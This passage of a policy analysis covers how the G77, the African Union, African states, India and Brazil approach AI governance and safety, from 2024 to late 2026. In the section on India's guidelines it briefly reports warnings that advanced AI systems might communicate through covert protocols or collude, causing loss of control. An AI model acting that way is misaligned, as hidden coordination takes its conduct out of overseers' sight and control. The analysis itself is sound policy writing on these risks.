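A week before the Geneva session, the Panel published its Preliminary Report, which gave evidence that computing power is concentrated and that safeguards lag behind capabilities. In Geneva the G77 said the report "confirms, through scientific evidence" many concerns that developing countries had raised, and it listed the findings on concentration and unequal capacity but not the one on safeguards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did take up that finding, naming safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute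 that reports on UN meetings. The G77 did not misrepresent the Panel, but it cited only the findings that supported its existing position.

### What the G77 asked for, January to July 2026

The G77 made four statements on the Dialogue, three in the preparatory talks in New York and one in Geneva. The statements differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

On 13 January the group set out its opening position. It wanted financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries", and a government-led process. It wanted AI to be reliable, explainable and ethical, but did not mention safety or risk.

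The April statement was mostly about the programme, and it is the most revealing about how small delegations experience these meetings. The G77 asked what had become of the travel support that resolution 79/325 provides for. It wanted no simultaneous sessions, more time for ministers to speak and more time with the Panel's experts. It pointed out that the co-chairs' outline omitted the Global Fund on AI. It also asked the Dialogue to take up several subjects that summit declarations had largely avoided:

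- the energy and water that data centres use, and the critical minerals for AI that often come from the Global South;
- the effects of AI on jobs;
- the accountability of companies and technology platforms;
- "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council.

The organisers met some of these requests. They invited member states and other participants to co-chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. But they did not meet the G77's request to avoid overlapping sessions. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the session on AI's social and economic implications and the session on AI divides for the same two hours on 6 July. The G77 had wanted to raise jobs and sanctions in the first and finance in the second, so a government with one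 delegate in Geneva could not attend both.

The May statement is the sharpest of the four. The G77 said that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control data, infrastructure and computing power, and that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI. It called for technology transfer on fair terms and for access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others use to build applications. It also warned that measures that "restrict technology flows" risk widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined".

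That warning is the closest the G77 came to the gatekeeping charge, though it is milder. The group asked governments to justify their restrictions, without accusing anyone of bad faith or demanding an end to export controls. That is a reasonable request when a measure aimed at one rival also affects dozens of other countries. But the G77 made no exception for restrictions that protect people. A delegate could cite the May wording against a ban on selling advanced chips to a military competitor or against a decision to withhold a model that could help someone attack a power grid, since both restrict technology flows. The G77 also did not say who should examine restrictions or by what test.

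The warning also matters more to some members of the bloc than to others. After the 2024 resolution, Fu Cong objected to American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI, so for China the wording is clearly aimed at US restrictions. Many poorer members face more basic obstacles that lifting every export control would not remove. In May the G77 described these as high costs, weak connectivity and too little electricity.

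By July the G77 had dropped the warning about technology flows and the complaint about the North. Its Geneva statement made four requests instead:

1. Make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, going beyond one-off training to strengthen universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations.
2. Put into practice the voluntary financing options that the Secretary-General had proposed.
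3. Turn the Dialogue into a place where governments find partners and technical help, as well as exchange views.
4. Have the Panel, the Dialogue and the UN agencies work together, so that evidence leads to policy and policy to practical support.

A donor government could accept these requests without changing its trade policy. The G77 may have moderated its language to get a result in Geneva, or its members may have found it easier to agree on a shorter list, but the statements don't show which.

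### Safety, and the condition attached to it

None of the four July requests concerns safety. The G77 addressed safety near the end of its speech, endorsing "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI, human oversight and safeguards against bias, on condition that every country gets "concrete support" in applying such principles.

The condition makes sense for duties that a developing country would have to carry out itself. A health ministry cannot audit a diagnostic system without trained staff, and a regulator cannot usefully demand transparency from a supplier if no one on its staff can understand what the supplier discloses. Since the G77 wants capacity-building to include regulators, some of the money it asks for would pay for safety work.

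The condition is much less relevant to frontier AI. The most important duties there, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release or delaying it when the tests go badly, fall on a few companies and the governments that can regulate them. Those companies can act whether or not the G77 receives support. In July, the G77 could have called on them to act and given up nothing, since hardly any of its members host such a company. Its silence seems to reflect its priorities, and the statements show no sign that it opposes such duties.

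When the G77 said in May that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", it was mainly talking about present harms. The sentence comes in a passage on ethics, after concerns about biased algorithms, surveillance and manipulation, and the next sentence calls for safeguards against "discrimination, bias, exclusion and other potential harms". The group also wanted countries to carry out the risk analysis themselves, following UNESCO's ethical principles, so it had national rules in mind more than an international regulator. The context does not support reading the statement as a demand for binding rules on frontier developers, even though "systemic risk" is the legal term in the EU's AI Act for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

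Even on the narrow reading, the sentence matters. Many G77 members signed the New Delhi Declaration, which is built on voluntary measures, in February, and three months later their bloc said that such measures are not enough. If company promises cannot be trusted to prevent biased lending, it would be hard to argue that they are enough to guard against biological weapons. Diplomats who want developing countries to support binding rules on frontier AI could start from this sentence, although the G77 did not repeat it in Geneva.

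### What the written consultation can show

ITU reported that in the more than 1,500 written submissions to the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The questionnaire does not support reading this difference as a contest between development and safety.

The form itself is visible in the answer that the OECD (2026) submitted. Respondents saw seven themes taken from resolution 79/325:

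- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- capacity-building;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- interoperability between national approaches;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software and other open resources.

Respondents could select up to four themes as priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". They were not asked to rank their choices, so a theme presumably came first in a group because more of that group's members chose it than any other theme.

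A government could therefore choose both capacity-building and safety. For example, if 100 governments replied and 90 ticked capacity-building while 88 ticked safety, capacity-building would rank first, but at least 78 governments would have chosen both. ITU's press release ranks the themes but gives no percentages, so the real gap could be this small or very wide.

The question asked what each organisation wanted to work on, so a ministry that needs trained staff has good reason to tick capacity-building whatever it thinks about dangerous models. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is also a broad label. A respondent worried about faulty medical software would tick the same box as one worried about loss of human control, so the high score for safety outside governments does not measure support for the frontier-risk agenda.

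A breakdown by region or income would best show how the Global South differs from richer countries. The UN held regional consultations and received submissions from all its regional groups, but the press release reports the ranking by type of respondent only. If most of the governments that replied were from poor countries, the ranking may reflect the development-first position quite well. If many were from rich countries, it may show that finance and foreign ministries everywhere support capacity-building, which is popular and uncontroversial.

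It is also unclear what the organisers did with the answers. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on human rights in the technology sector, reported that participants in a Geneva side event thought UN processes on AI had not been transparent about how contributions from outside government shape the results.

### The missing words on human rights

The session on 6 and 7 July drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a later post by Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, criticised the G77's statement for not mentioning human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU and Australia, by contrast, spoke of AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay, whose delegation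 read out the G77's text, did the same in its national statement.

The criticism applies to the whole year, since the G77 did not mention human rights in January, April or May either. The group worries about surveillance and discrimination and could have appealed to established human rights law, but it chose vaguer terms such as "people-centred" and "respect for international law". This weakens its case on present harms. In many countries, a person whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a benefit can bring a claim under human rights law, but the term "people-centred" gives them no legal basis to sue.

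Uruguay's two statements suggest why the words are missing from the G77's text. The bloc has well over a hundred members, including some governments that jail their critics, so it uses terms that all of them can accept, and members that want to go further do so in their own statements. The G77's text is therefore a poor guide to any one member's views on rights. The three scholars found the same omission in Japan's statement, so it is not peculiar to developing countries.

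Mentioning human rights doesn't prove much either. The Russian draft resolution of November 2026 has a clause on respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and North Korea was one of its co-sponsors, as CNews reported. A government's acceptance of outside scrutiny of its own use of AI would be better evidence. The G77 did not propose such scrutiny, and in July it asked for "full respect for national sovereignty".

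### The Co-Chairs' Summary

The Geneva dialogue ended with a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a declaration signed by governments. The co-chairs described four areas of "emerging convergence", and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the text of all four.

The G77 did well on the first two. The co-chairs wrote that AI holds promise for development provided "that capacity, not access alone, is built", which is close to the group's own argument. They recognised divides in computing power, data and skills, and called sustained investment and "access to relevant technologies and resources" essential. They did not use the G77's phrase "technology transfer", which implies that the owner of a technology hands over the knowledge behind it.

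The third area is human rights, particularly the protection of children from AI-related harms. It was included in the summary without the G77's help. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil-society groups asked for a more rights-based framework at the second session.

In the fourth area, the co-chairs called the UN a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation on AI. This is clearly weaker than the G77's phrase, "most legitimate and inclusive forum". It describes the UN as a place to meet, without claiming that it has more authority than the summits or the G7.

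Safety is not one of the four areas. The co-chairs mentioned that governments should weigh opportunities against risks, but nothing in the four areas refers to testing, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. This is surprising, given that most groups in the consultation had put safety first and the Panel had just warned about failing safeguards. The most likely explanation is that a list of points of convergence can include only what nobody strongly disputes. The three legal scholars found a similar gap in the statements, which offered very little on where governments could act to keep AI from threatening peace or security. They thought universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the one recurring theme that might lead to commitments.

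The G77 therefore left Geneva with its main concern at the centre of the agenda. As far as the published texts show, it neither pushed safety off the agenda nor argued for keeping it there.

### The November vote

The agreement of 2024 and 2025 did not last. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Donald Trump said the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead, according to CNews. In November Russia brought its draft on civilian AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors.

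Much of the draft could have come from a G77 statement. Russia asked for wider access, a warning against monopoly, support for the Panel and the Dialogue, and confirmation of the UN's role. Yet the committee split by 79 votes to 57, and the objections EconoTimes reported were largely about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also described their objections as mainly procedural. The United States objected to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

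The same committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3. That was 55 more votes in favor than the AI draft received, which suggests that many developing countries that normally vote together on economic questions did not want to follow Russia on AI. Mexico voted for the AI draft but asked the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. The 79 to 57 vote on the draft does not measure total support for development-first AI policies or opposition to helping poorer countries.

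### Proposals for money

Finance has moved more slowly than anything else on the UN track. In July 2025, the Secretary-General delivered the report that the Compact had requested. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN, 2025) compares what countries need with what is available and sets out options for closing the gap. The aim is for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Below that level, a country cannot use or govern AI for itself.

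The UN's page tracking the Compact marks this milestone as completed, referring to the submission of a report. The G77 welcomed the report in January 2026, noted in April that the Global Fund was missing from the plans for Geneva, and asked in July for the options to be put into practice. Neither the co-chairs' four areas of convergence nor CADE's account of the summary mentions a pledge.

The G77's position on funding has a weak point. In May it asked for "adequate, predictable and accessible" resources, but in July it endorsed voluntary financing, which lets donors give less each year or stop. The bloc had already said voluntary approaches were not enough to control AI's risks, and it has no better reason to expect them to fund capacity. It probably settled for them because the Compact had provided only for voluntary funding. Assessed contributions, which every member must pay as a share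 of the UN budget, would have needed the agreement of governments such as the United States, which objects to the Panel itself.

Even attending the Dialogue is hard for the poorest members to afford. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. When the committee voted on the Russian draft in November, Zambia abstained, explaining that nobody had secured the resources for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully.

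## The African Union's AI strategy and the Africa Declaration

African governments had jointly made the same complaint as Zambia two years earlier, in July 2024, when the African Union (AU) adopted an AI strategy. The strategy lists the cost of travel as one reason Africa has so little presence in talks on AI governance. Most AU members negotiate on AI through the G77 and, like the G77, treat AI first as a means of development, but their own joint texts are more specific about what they fear from it.

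### How the AU agreed on a strategy

In 2019, African communications ministers asked for a working group on a common African stance on AI, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). They approved an outline of the strategy only in November 2023. The AU Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and finished the text with technical help from UNESCO. The ministers endorsed it unanimously in June, according to the AU's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Executive Council, where every member state has a seat, adopted it in Accra in July. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could prepare the way for a binding regional agreement.

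The AU set fifteen areas of action under five headings: gaining the benefits of AI, reducing its risks, building capabilities, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. Agriculture, health and education are its highest-priority sectors. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members were to write national strategies, set up governance bodies and raise money. After a review in 2027, they would start the core projects in 2028. As of late 2026, the AU should have nearly finished its preparations, and no core project is due to start yet.

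The strategy's economic case is weaker than its ambition. It acknowledges that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa "is lacking" and relies on global estimates by consultancies. It cites a PwC estimate that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". These figures cannot both be right, because the strategy elsewhere puts the continent's GDP at about $3.4 trillion, and $1.5 trillion would be 44% of that.

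### Risks in the strategy

The strategy has a chapter on the main risks of AI in Africa, which names ten in four groups:

- environmental: emissions, water use and electronic waste, which the drafters treat as one risk;
- "system-level": biased systems, and breaches of privacy;
- structural: wider gender gaps, lost jobs, the AI divide, and the use of creative work without permission;
- risks to African values: disinformation and hate speech that divide societies, threats to democracy and human rights, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

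Almost all of these are present harms or extensions of them, and the list does not include loss of control over AI systems or help with weapons of mass destruction. Unlike the G77, whose statements never mentioned human rights, the AU made them a guiding principle and tied them to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Many of the same governments back both sets of texts, so African reluctance is unlikely to explain the G77's silence.

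A separate section covers safety and security. Its definition of a safe system is close to ordinary cybersecurity, in that outsiders cannot break in and operators quickly find and contain any breach. The section then lists three kinds of threat from generative AI, taken from an annex to a British government paper on frontier AI: digital crime and cyberattacks, damage to political systems, and physical danger as AI enters critical infrastructure and military equipment. It adds a military risk of its own, that a system which wrongly predicts a conflict could help cause it by leading each side to raise its guard in response to the other.

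Existential risk appears in one recommendation, on diplomacy, which says the AU Commission should lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The recommendation does not include an institution or programme of work. Elsewhere the AU asks for African-led research on long-term risks to African societies. These could include catastrophic risks, but the AU's examples are value systems and the labour market. The AU wants Africa to have a voice on existential risk but has yet to work out its position.

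The proposal closest to the frontier-risk agenda is a regional AI Ethics Board, which would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. This review before development would be stricter than anything in the summit declarations. But the developers of the largest systems work outside Africa, and the board would have no legal power to make them apply.

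The strategy places no direct duty on those companies. The AU warns that technology developed outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, but it asks the private sector for investment and help with data, computing power and skills. Foreign suppliers would face obligations only indirectly, through measures that each member state would have to create for itself. The measures the AU recommends are public procurement standards, public registers of the AI systems in use and of incidents involving them, and independent bodies that can enforce rules and offer redress. The AU also wants AI development to rely mainly on African investment, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities". It wrote this two years before the June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic.

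### The Africa Declaration

Ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence on 4 April 2025 in Kigali, Rwanda, at the first Global AI Summit on Africa. The signatories are 52 states, the AU itself and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development, according to the full text reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *A is for Africa*, by the law firm Deneys, also gives the number of states as 52. Owili's *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, a report for Kenya's national broadcaster, miscounts the signatory countries as 54, which is the total number of signatories.

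The three AU members missing from the list are Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and the Sahrawi Republic. Their absence may have nothing to do with AI. The DRC, for instance, was then accusing Rwanda of backing rebels on Congolese territory.

The signatories promised a great deal:

- AI education for young people at all levels, and stronger PhD programmes;
- a framework for open African data sets and models;
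- "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region of the continent, with affordable access for universities and start-ups;
- "Africa-first" procurement of AI;
- a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, drawing on public, private and philanthropic money.

They also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel and an Africa AI Council. The council would work under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission and the ITU co-chair.

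Little of the Declaration is about risk. The signatories used the word "risks" three times without specifying any. They called for safeguards "to prevent harm and protect privacy", but did not use the words "safety", "frontier", "catastrophic" or "existential". They did cite the "foundational outcomes" of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. Only three African states had signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, so for most of the signatories this was a first endorsement of them. The endorsement is weak, because the signatories cited the outcomes with the phrase "having regard to", which in diplomatic drafting only makes a document part of the background.

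The Declaration contains no safety duty for foreign developers either. "Africa-first" procurement is meant to build African companies, and it would put foreign sellers at a disadvantage whether their models were safe or dangerous.

The signatories can reply that they did not need to repeat the strategy's list of risks because they aligned the Declaration with that strategy. The Declaration was also aimed at potential funders and partners. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) reports that the technology company Qhala, Smart Africa and a Rwandan technology centre facilitated the work, and that the Gates Foundation supported the launch. A text meant to attract money and partners would naturally concentrate on what they could pay for, but this does not excuse its vagueness about delivery. CIO Africa's *Africa’s AI Declaration Is A Good Start*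 praised the commitments but called the text "very, very fluffy in parts". The signatories wrote "we shall" throughout, without deadlines or any arrangement for checking progress.

### The Peace and Security Council

The AU's Peace and Security Council, which handles conflict prevention and peace operations, focuses more on security. It has held three meetings on AI since 2024. These also covered military uses, which the UN General Assembly's two 2024 resolutions left out.

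The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2024) records the Council's first meeting on AI, held on 13 June 2024, the day the AU announced that ministers had endorsed its AI strategy. Members stressed AI's potential to "revolutionise societies", according to *AUPSC Communiqué*, a summary by the UN's office at the AU (UNOAU). But they also asked for an expert group to propose options for governing AI in Africa, "including its military application", and to report every six months. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Amani Africa, a research organisation that follows the Council, quotes this request.

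At the second meeting, in March 2025, ministers proposed using AI in peace operations, early warning and preventive diplomacy, and called for a Common African Position on AI and an African Charter on AI. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chair of the AU Commission, said AI could also trace the financing of terrorism, track public spending and analyse voting patterns to detect election fraud, according to ENA's *AU Highlights AI’s Transformative Potential for Peace, Security and Governance*. Governments could use such tools against their opponents, and this danger is a large part of the African case for AI safety.

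The African Union Peace and Security Council returned to the subject on 16 April 2026, in a meeting titled "Artificial Intelligence: Governance, Peace and Security", according to its *Communiqué* (2026). Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, chaired the meeting. According to ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026), he described AI as already reshaping institutions. Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, proposed African systems for monitoring, early warning and rapid response, mainly against manipulated information and hate speech. He also wanted frameworks for dealing with digital platforms, according to APAnews' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*. His proposal comes closer to a joint approach to foreign technology companies than anything in the strategy or the Declaration, though it concerns the spread of content more than the building of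 models.

In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) describe a change in the Council's outlook over this period and argue that AI is developing faster than national and international guardrails. Their title fits the difference in tone between the first and third meetings, but a Charter on AI would be better evidence of a change, because states could join it and accept obligations.

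### A proposed African agenda for AI safety

The fullest African argument about AI safety comes from researchers, in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025). Most of its 25 authors are at African institutions. They argue that AI safety is Africa's concern too, that the continent faces the same risks as other regions with fewer means of coping, and that governance that leaves out African evidence will miss some of the harm.

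The Global Index on Responsible AI surveyed 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa. Only 11 of the 41 had any evidence of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, whether by government or by others. Africa also had the lowest average score of any region. The index covers November 2021 to November 2023, so it doesn't reflect anything governments have done since the AU adopted its strategy.

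Segun and colleagues sort the risks into the three categories used by the 2025 International AI Safety Report (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and give African examples of each.

*Malicious use.* OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Police in Uganda said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, but activists fear the government will use it against dissent. Segun and colleagues also cover extremist groups, voice-cloning fraud and abusive deepfakes of women.

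*Malfunctions.* Models trained mostly on American and European data work less well in African clinics and classrooms. Moderation systems flag acceptable posts and miss harmful ones. Meta's systems wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in a 2020 case from the Middle East and North Africa, but let violent content through during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia.

*Systemic risks.* According to its outsourcing industry, Kenya has almost two million digital workers, and automation threatens the entry-level work that several English-speaking African countries have tried to attract. Data centres compete for water in dry regions.

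Segun and colleagues use the same categories as the International AI Safety Report but place different risks in them. The report's 2025 edition listed biological and chemical attacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Segun and colleagues do not discuss biological or chemical weapons, and their heading on militarisation and "loss of control" covers drones that kill civilians and militants who might seize AI-enabled weapons. These are cases of people losing control of equipment to other people, rather than of an AI system evading its operators. The paper therefore shows that the report's framework can accommodate African priorities, but it adds little to the evidence on the most severe frontier risks.

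Its argument about compute does bear on those risks. Testing what a frontier model can do takes a lot of computing power, and Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so an African government would struggle to gather its own evidence on whether a model was dangerous. Capacity-building and frontier safety both depend on access to compute, a connection the G77 did not make clear in its statements.

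Segun and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most exposed to harm.
2. Create an African AI Safety Institute, which would test local models and seek enough compute to evaluate frontier ones.
3. Teach the public about AI and its risks, from schoolchildren to officials.
4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages.
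5. Hold an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

Besides exchanging views, the forum would publish a yearly report on incidents and negotiate collectively with global technology companies over terms and safeguards. Collective negotiation is the most practical answer in any of these texts to the problem of foreign developers, because companies might listen to a bloc of 55 states, while a single African regulator has little bargaining power.

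Much of the plan was already AU policy on paper. The strategy covers human rights and public literacy, and it includes plans for an annual conference on AI safety and security, a centre of excellence to study such risks, and an expert group on peace and security. The AU had clearly carried out the last of these by mid-2025, when it had appointed an advisory group. Morocco's proposal of April 2026 overlaps with the early-warning system, but it came from one member state. The safety institute did not exist when Segun and colleagues wrote, and they were still recommending the annual conference a year after the AU had promised it.

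### Kenya, Rwanda, Nigeria and South Africa

African governments share common texts on AI but differ widely in what they do at home. The AU counted six members with stand-alone AI strategies in 2024. Okolo and Raji counted 13 a year later, including drafts. Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria were among them, but South Africa was not.

Kenya has gone furthest of any African country on AI safety. It is the only one in the international network of AI safety institutes, and the only one for which the Global Index found evidence on safety from government policy, government action and groups outside government. Some of that evidence is thin, since the policy is a passage about a future AI strategy in a digital plan. A 2023 bill would set up a professional society to license work on robotics and AI, but critics consider it too narrow and hard to enforce.

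Rwanda seeks to attract investment and host discussions on AI. Its national policy is to become "Africa's AI lab" and a champion of responsible AI. The policy combines ethical guidelines with plans to improve data and procurement. Opening the Kigali summit, President Paul Kagame said that Africa "must not be just a market for AI", according to UNDP's *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*.

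Legislators have taken the lead in Nigeria, where four consolidated AI bills passed their second reading in the House of Representatives in December 2024. One would require risk assessment, make developers and users accountable, and impose penalties. If it became law and the authorities applied it to foreign companies, it would bind them, which the AU's texts do not. Okolo and Raji find that the bill lacks sufficient technical detail, and it does not sort systems by risk as the EU's AI Act does.

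South Africa published a policy framework for public comment in 2024. Its provisional section on safety covers cybersecurity for AI systems and frameworks for finding and reducing risks.

Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria had signed warnings about severe risk at Bletchley and Seoul, but neither the strategy's list nor the Declaration repeats them. Both texts concentrate on skills, data and infrastructure, which countries without an AI policy also need.

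### Money, compute and regulators

The AU did not attach a budget to its strategy. It planned to mobilise partners, create a regional fund and hold two forums on financing before 2030. In May 2025, participants from over 40 African countries were still calling for investment at a meeting in Addis Ababa, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). The $60 billion in the Declaration is a target, and the signatories did not name contributors or say what share their own treasuries would pay.

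Commercial offers are smaller but more definite. Segun and colleagues cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, and a $1 billion project in Kenya announced by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. These could deliver compute sooner than the fund, but under the foreign ownership that the AU wants to reduce. The AU put Africa's share of the world's large data centres at 1.8% in 2023, and estimated that the continent's existing centres met about 10% of demand.

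Regulation has a better base, since 36 African countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, by the counts that Segun and colleagues cite. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect data protection and governance laws to play a key role in regulating AI. These laws can address a lender's misuse of personal data, but they give no one the power to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Segun and colleagues also report that many states struggle to enforce the laws they have.

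African governments have clearly delivered advisory bodies. The AU has its advisory group on peace and security, and the Kigali summit launched the Africa AI Council, as reported in ENA's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa's AI Council*. Neither body is a regulator, and advice costs much less to provide than compute. The AU's 2027 review will be the first formal occasion to compare the strategy's promises with results. The Declaration sets no such date, so its signatories have no deadline for the $60 billion.

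## India and Brazil: similar diplomacy, different domestic rules

India and Brazil take similar positions on AI in international diplomacy but want different kinds of rules at home. Both have signed BRICS texts in favor of wider access to AI, a larger say for the Global South and a central role for the UN, and both voted for Russia's draft resolution on civilian AI in November 2026. India's government has decided that it does not need a separate AI law for now, while Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that would ban some uses of AI and regulate others according to risk.

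Comparing India and Brazil helps test the assumption that governments that put development first abroad will regulate lightly at home. The comparison is imperfect because India's policy is in operation, while Brazil's bill had still not passed the lower house of Congress when campaigning for the October 2026 elections began.

### India's guidelines

India's IT ministry appointed a drafting committee in July 2025, and the government released the committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November. The committee took its seven principles, or sutras, from a report that a central bank committee had written for the financial sector. Six of them, such as fairness and accountability, would fit into any rich country's guidance. The seventh, "Innovation over Restraint", is more distinctive because it holds that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, "all other things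 being equal". A regulator who finds a serious danger can answer that other things are not equal, so the principle decides only close cases, where whoever wants a restriction must justify it.

The committee recommended having sector regulators govern the uses of AI and leaving the underlying technology unregulated. It judged that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage, because existing laws cover many of the harms. Prosecutors can already use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against people who impersonate others with deepfakes. The committee proposed narrow amendments where it saw gaps. For example, it wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, since AI models that analyse radiology images could reveal the sex of a fetus.

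Two other tools are meant to fill gaps between existing laws. One is voluntary company commitments, some of which the government could later make compulsory. The other is what the committee called "techno-legal" measures, which build a legal requirement into the technology itself. The simplest example is a watermark that identifies an image as AI-generated. The committee acknowledged that malicious users can get around watermarks and that tracing content can threaten privacy.

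The existing laws are weaker than this approach requires. The committee relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act to stop developers from training models on personal data without consent, but the act, passed in 2023, was still not in force when the committee wrote. The Information Technology Act of 2000 defines "intermediaries", the online services that carry other people's content, broadly enough to include cyber cafés. The committee was unsure how that definition applies to systems that generate content themselves.

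That uncertainty could also hurt AI companies. Indian law protects online platforms from liability for what their users post if the platforms do not modify it. The committee thought this protection would probably not extend to many systems that generate or alter content. An AI developer in India could therefore face more legal risk than a social network, even without a new AI law.

### How Indian officials justify the approach

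Amal Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told the German broadcaster DW that India favours self-regulation and voluntary measures rather than detailed duties like the EU's, to give developers more freedom to innovate. The IT ministry's secretary described the focus as "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*. At the launch, the government's chief scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, summed up the spirit of the framework as "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

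The government soon had to deny that the guidelines left risky AI unregulated. In December 2025 the minister of state for IT, Jitin Prasada, said that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement within their legal mandates (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The guidelines themselves cannot forbid anything, so any restriction has to come from a regulator with power over the use in question. The central bank, for example, can stop a lender from using a biased credit model. But if the danger lies in a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use, it is unclear which regulator could act. The committee itself noted that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies.

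The development argument for the policy is stronger than the legal one. The committee described growth, inclusion and global competitiveness as the primary goal "at this stage", and pointed to Indian uses of AI in farming, health and education that work by voice and in many languages. It also cited the limited capacity of India's regulators. A country short of skilled officials may do better to enforce laws its courts already know than to set up a complicated new system without enough qualified staff.

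Although India regulates AI lightly, the state is active in the market. By August 2025 the government was offering startups and researchers more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, at subsidised rates. It was also covering up to a quarter of the computing costs of four startups building Indian foundation models, mostly in return for equity. The committee tied this spending to safety, since researchers need data and compute to test whether a system is fair or whether its safeguards work for a very large population.

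The committee believed that its approach "could benefit countries in the Global South". It mainly meant digital public infrastructure, shared public systems such as India's digital identity and payment platforms, on which companies can build cheap AI services. Other countries can copy the idea, but building the platforms would take them years. Relying on existing law is also hard to copy, because it works only where regulators enforce the laws they have, which many African states struggle to do.

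### Loss of control in the Indian guidelines

The drafters were more willing to discuss severe risk than India's diplomacy would suggest. They warned that advanced systems might communicate through covert protocols or work together in ways that spread disinformation, weaken security and "cause disruptive loss of control". They wanted monitoring standards, audit trails and human approval at critical decision points, and recommended exercises to anticipate new dangers. Three months later, governments at India's summit adopted the New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

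The same committee wanted India to build its own framework for assessing risk on "empirical evidence of harm". That is sensible for biased lending or fraud, where regulators can measure harm that has already happened. It is poorly suited to loss of control over AI or AI help with a biological weapon, where assessment is meant to prevent the harm. The committee's long-term plan does include new laws in response to "emerging risks and capabilities", and capabilities can be tested before anyone is hurt. India has set up an AI safety institute to do this kind of technical work, but enforcement stays with the sector regulators.

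### Brazil's AI bill

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced bill PL 2338/2023, and the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. The bill's aims include innovation, free enterprise and free competition, which India's committee would share. It also requires AI to respect human rights and democratic values, according to Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial*. India's committee did not put its aims into a draft law.

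The bill follows the EU in sorting AI systems by risk, and it would ban uses in the highest category. According to A Gazeta, these include systems that help people sexually exploit children, and "social scoring" by public authorities, in which the state ranks people by their behaviour and unfairly gives or denies them services as a result. Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara* adds autonomous weapons and attempts to predict crimes from personality traits.

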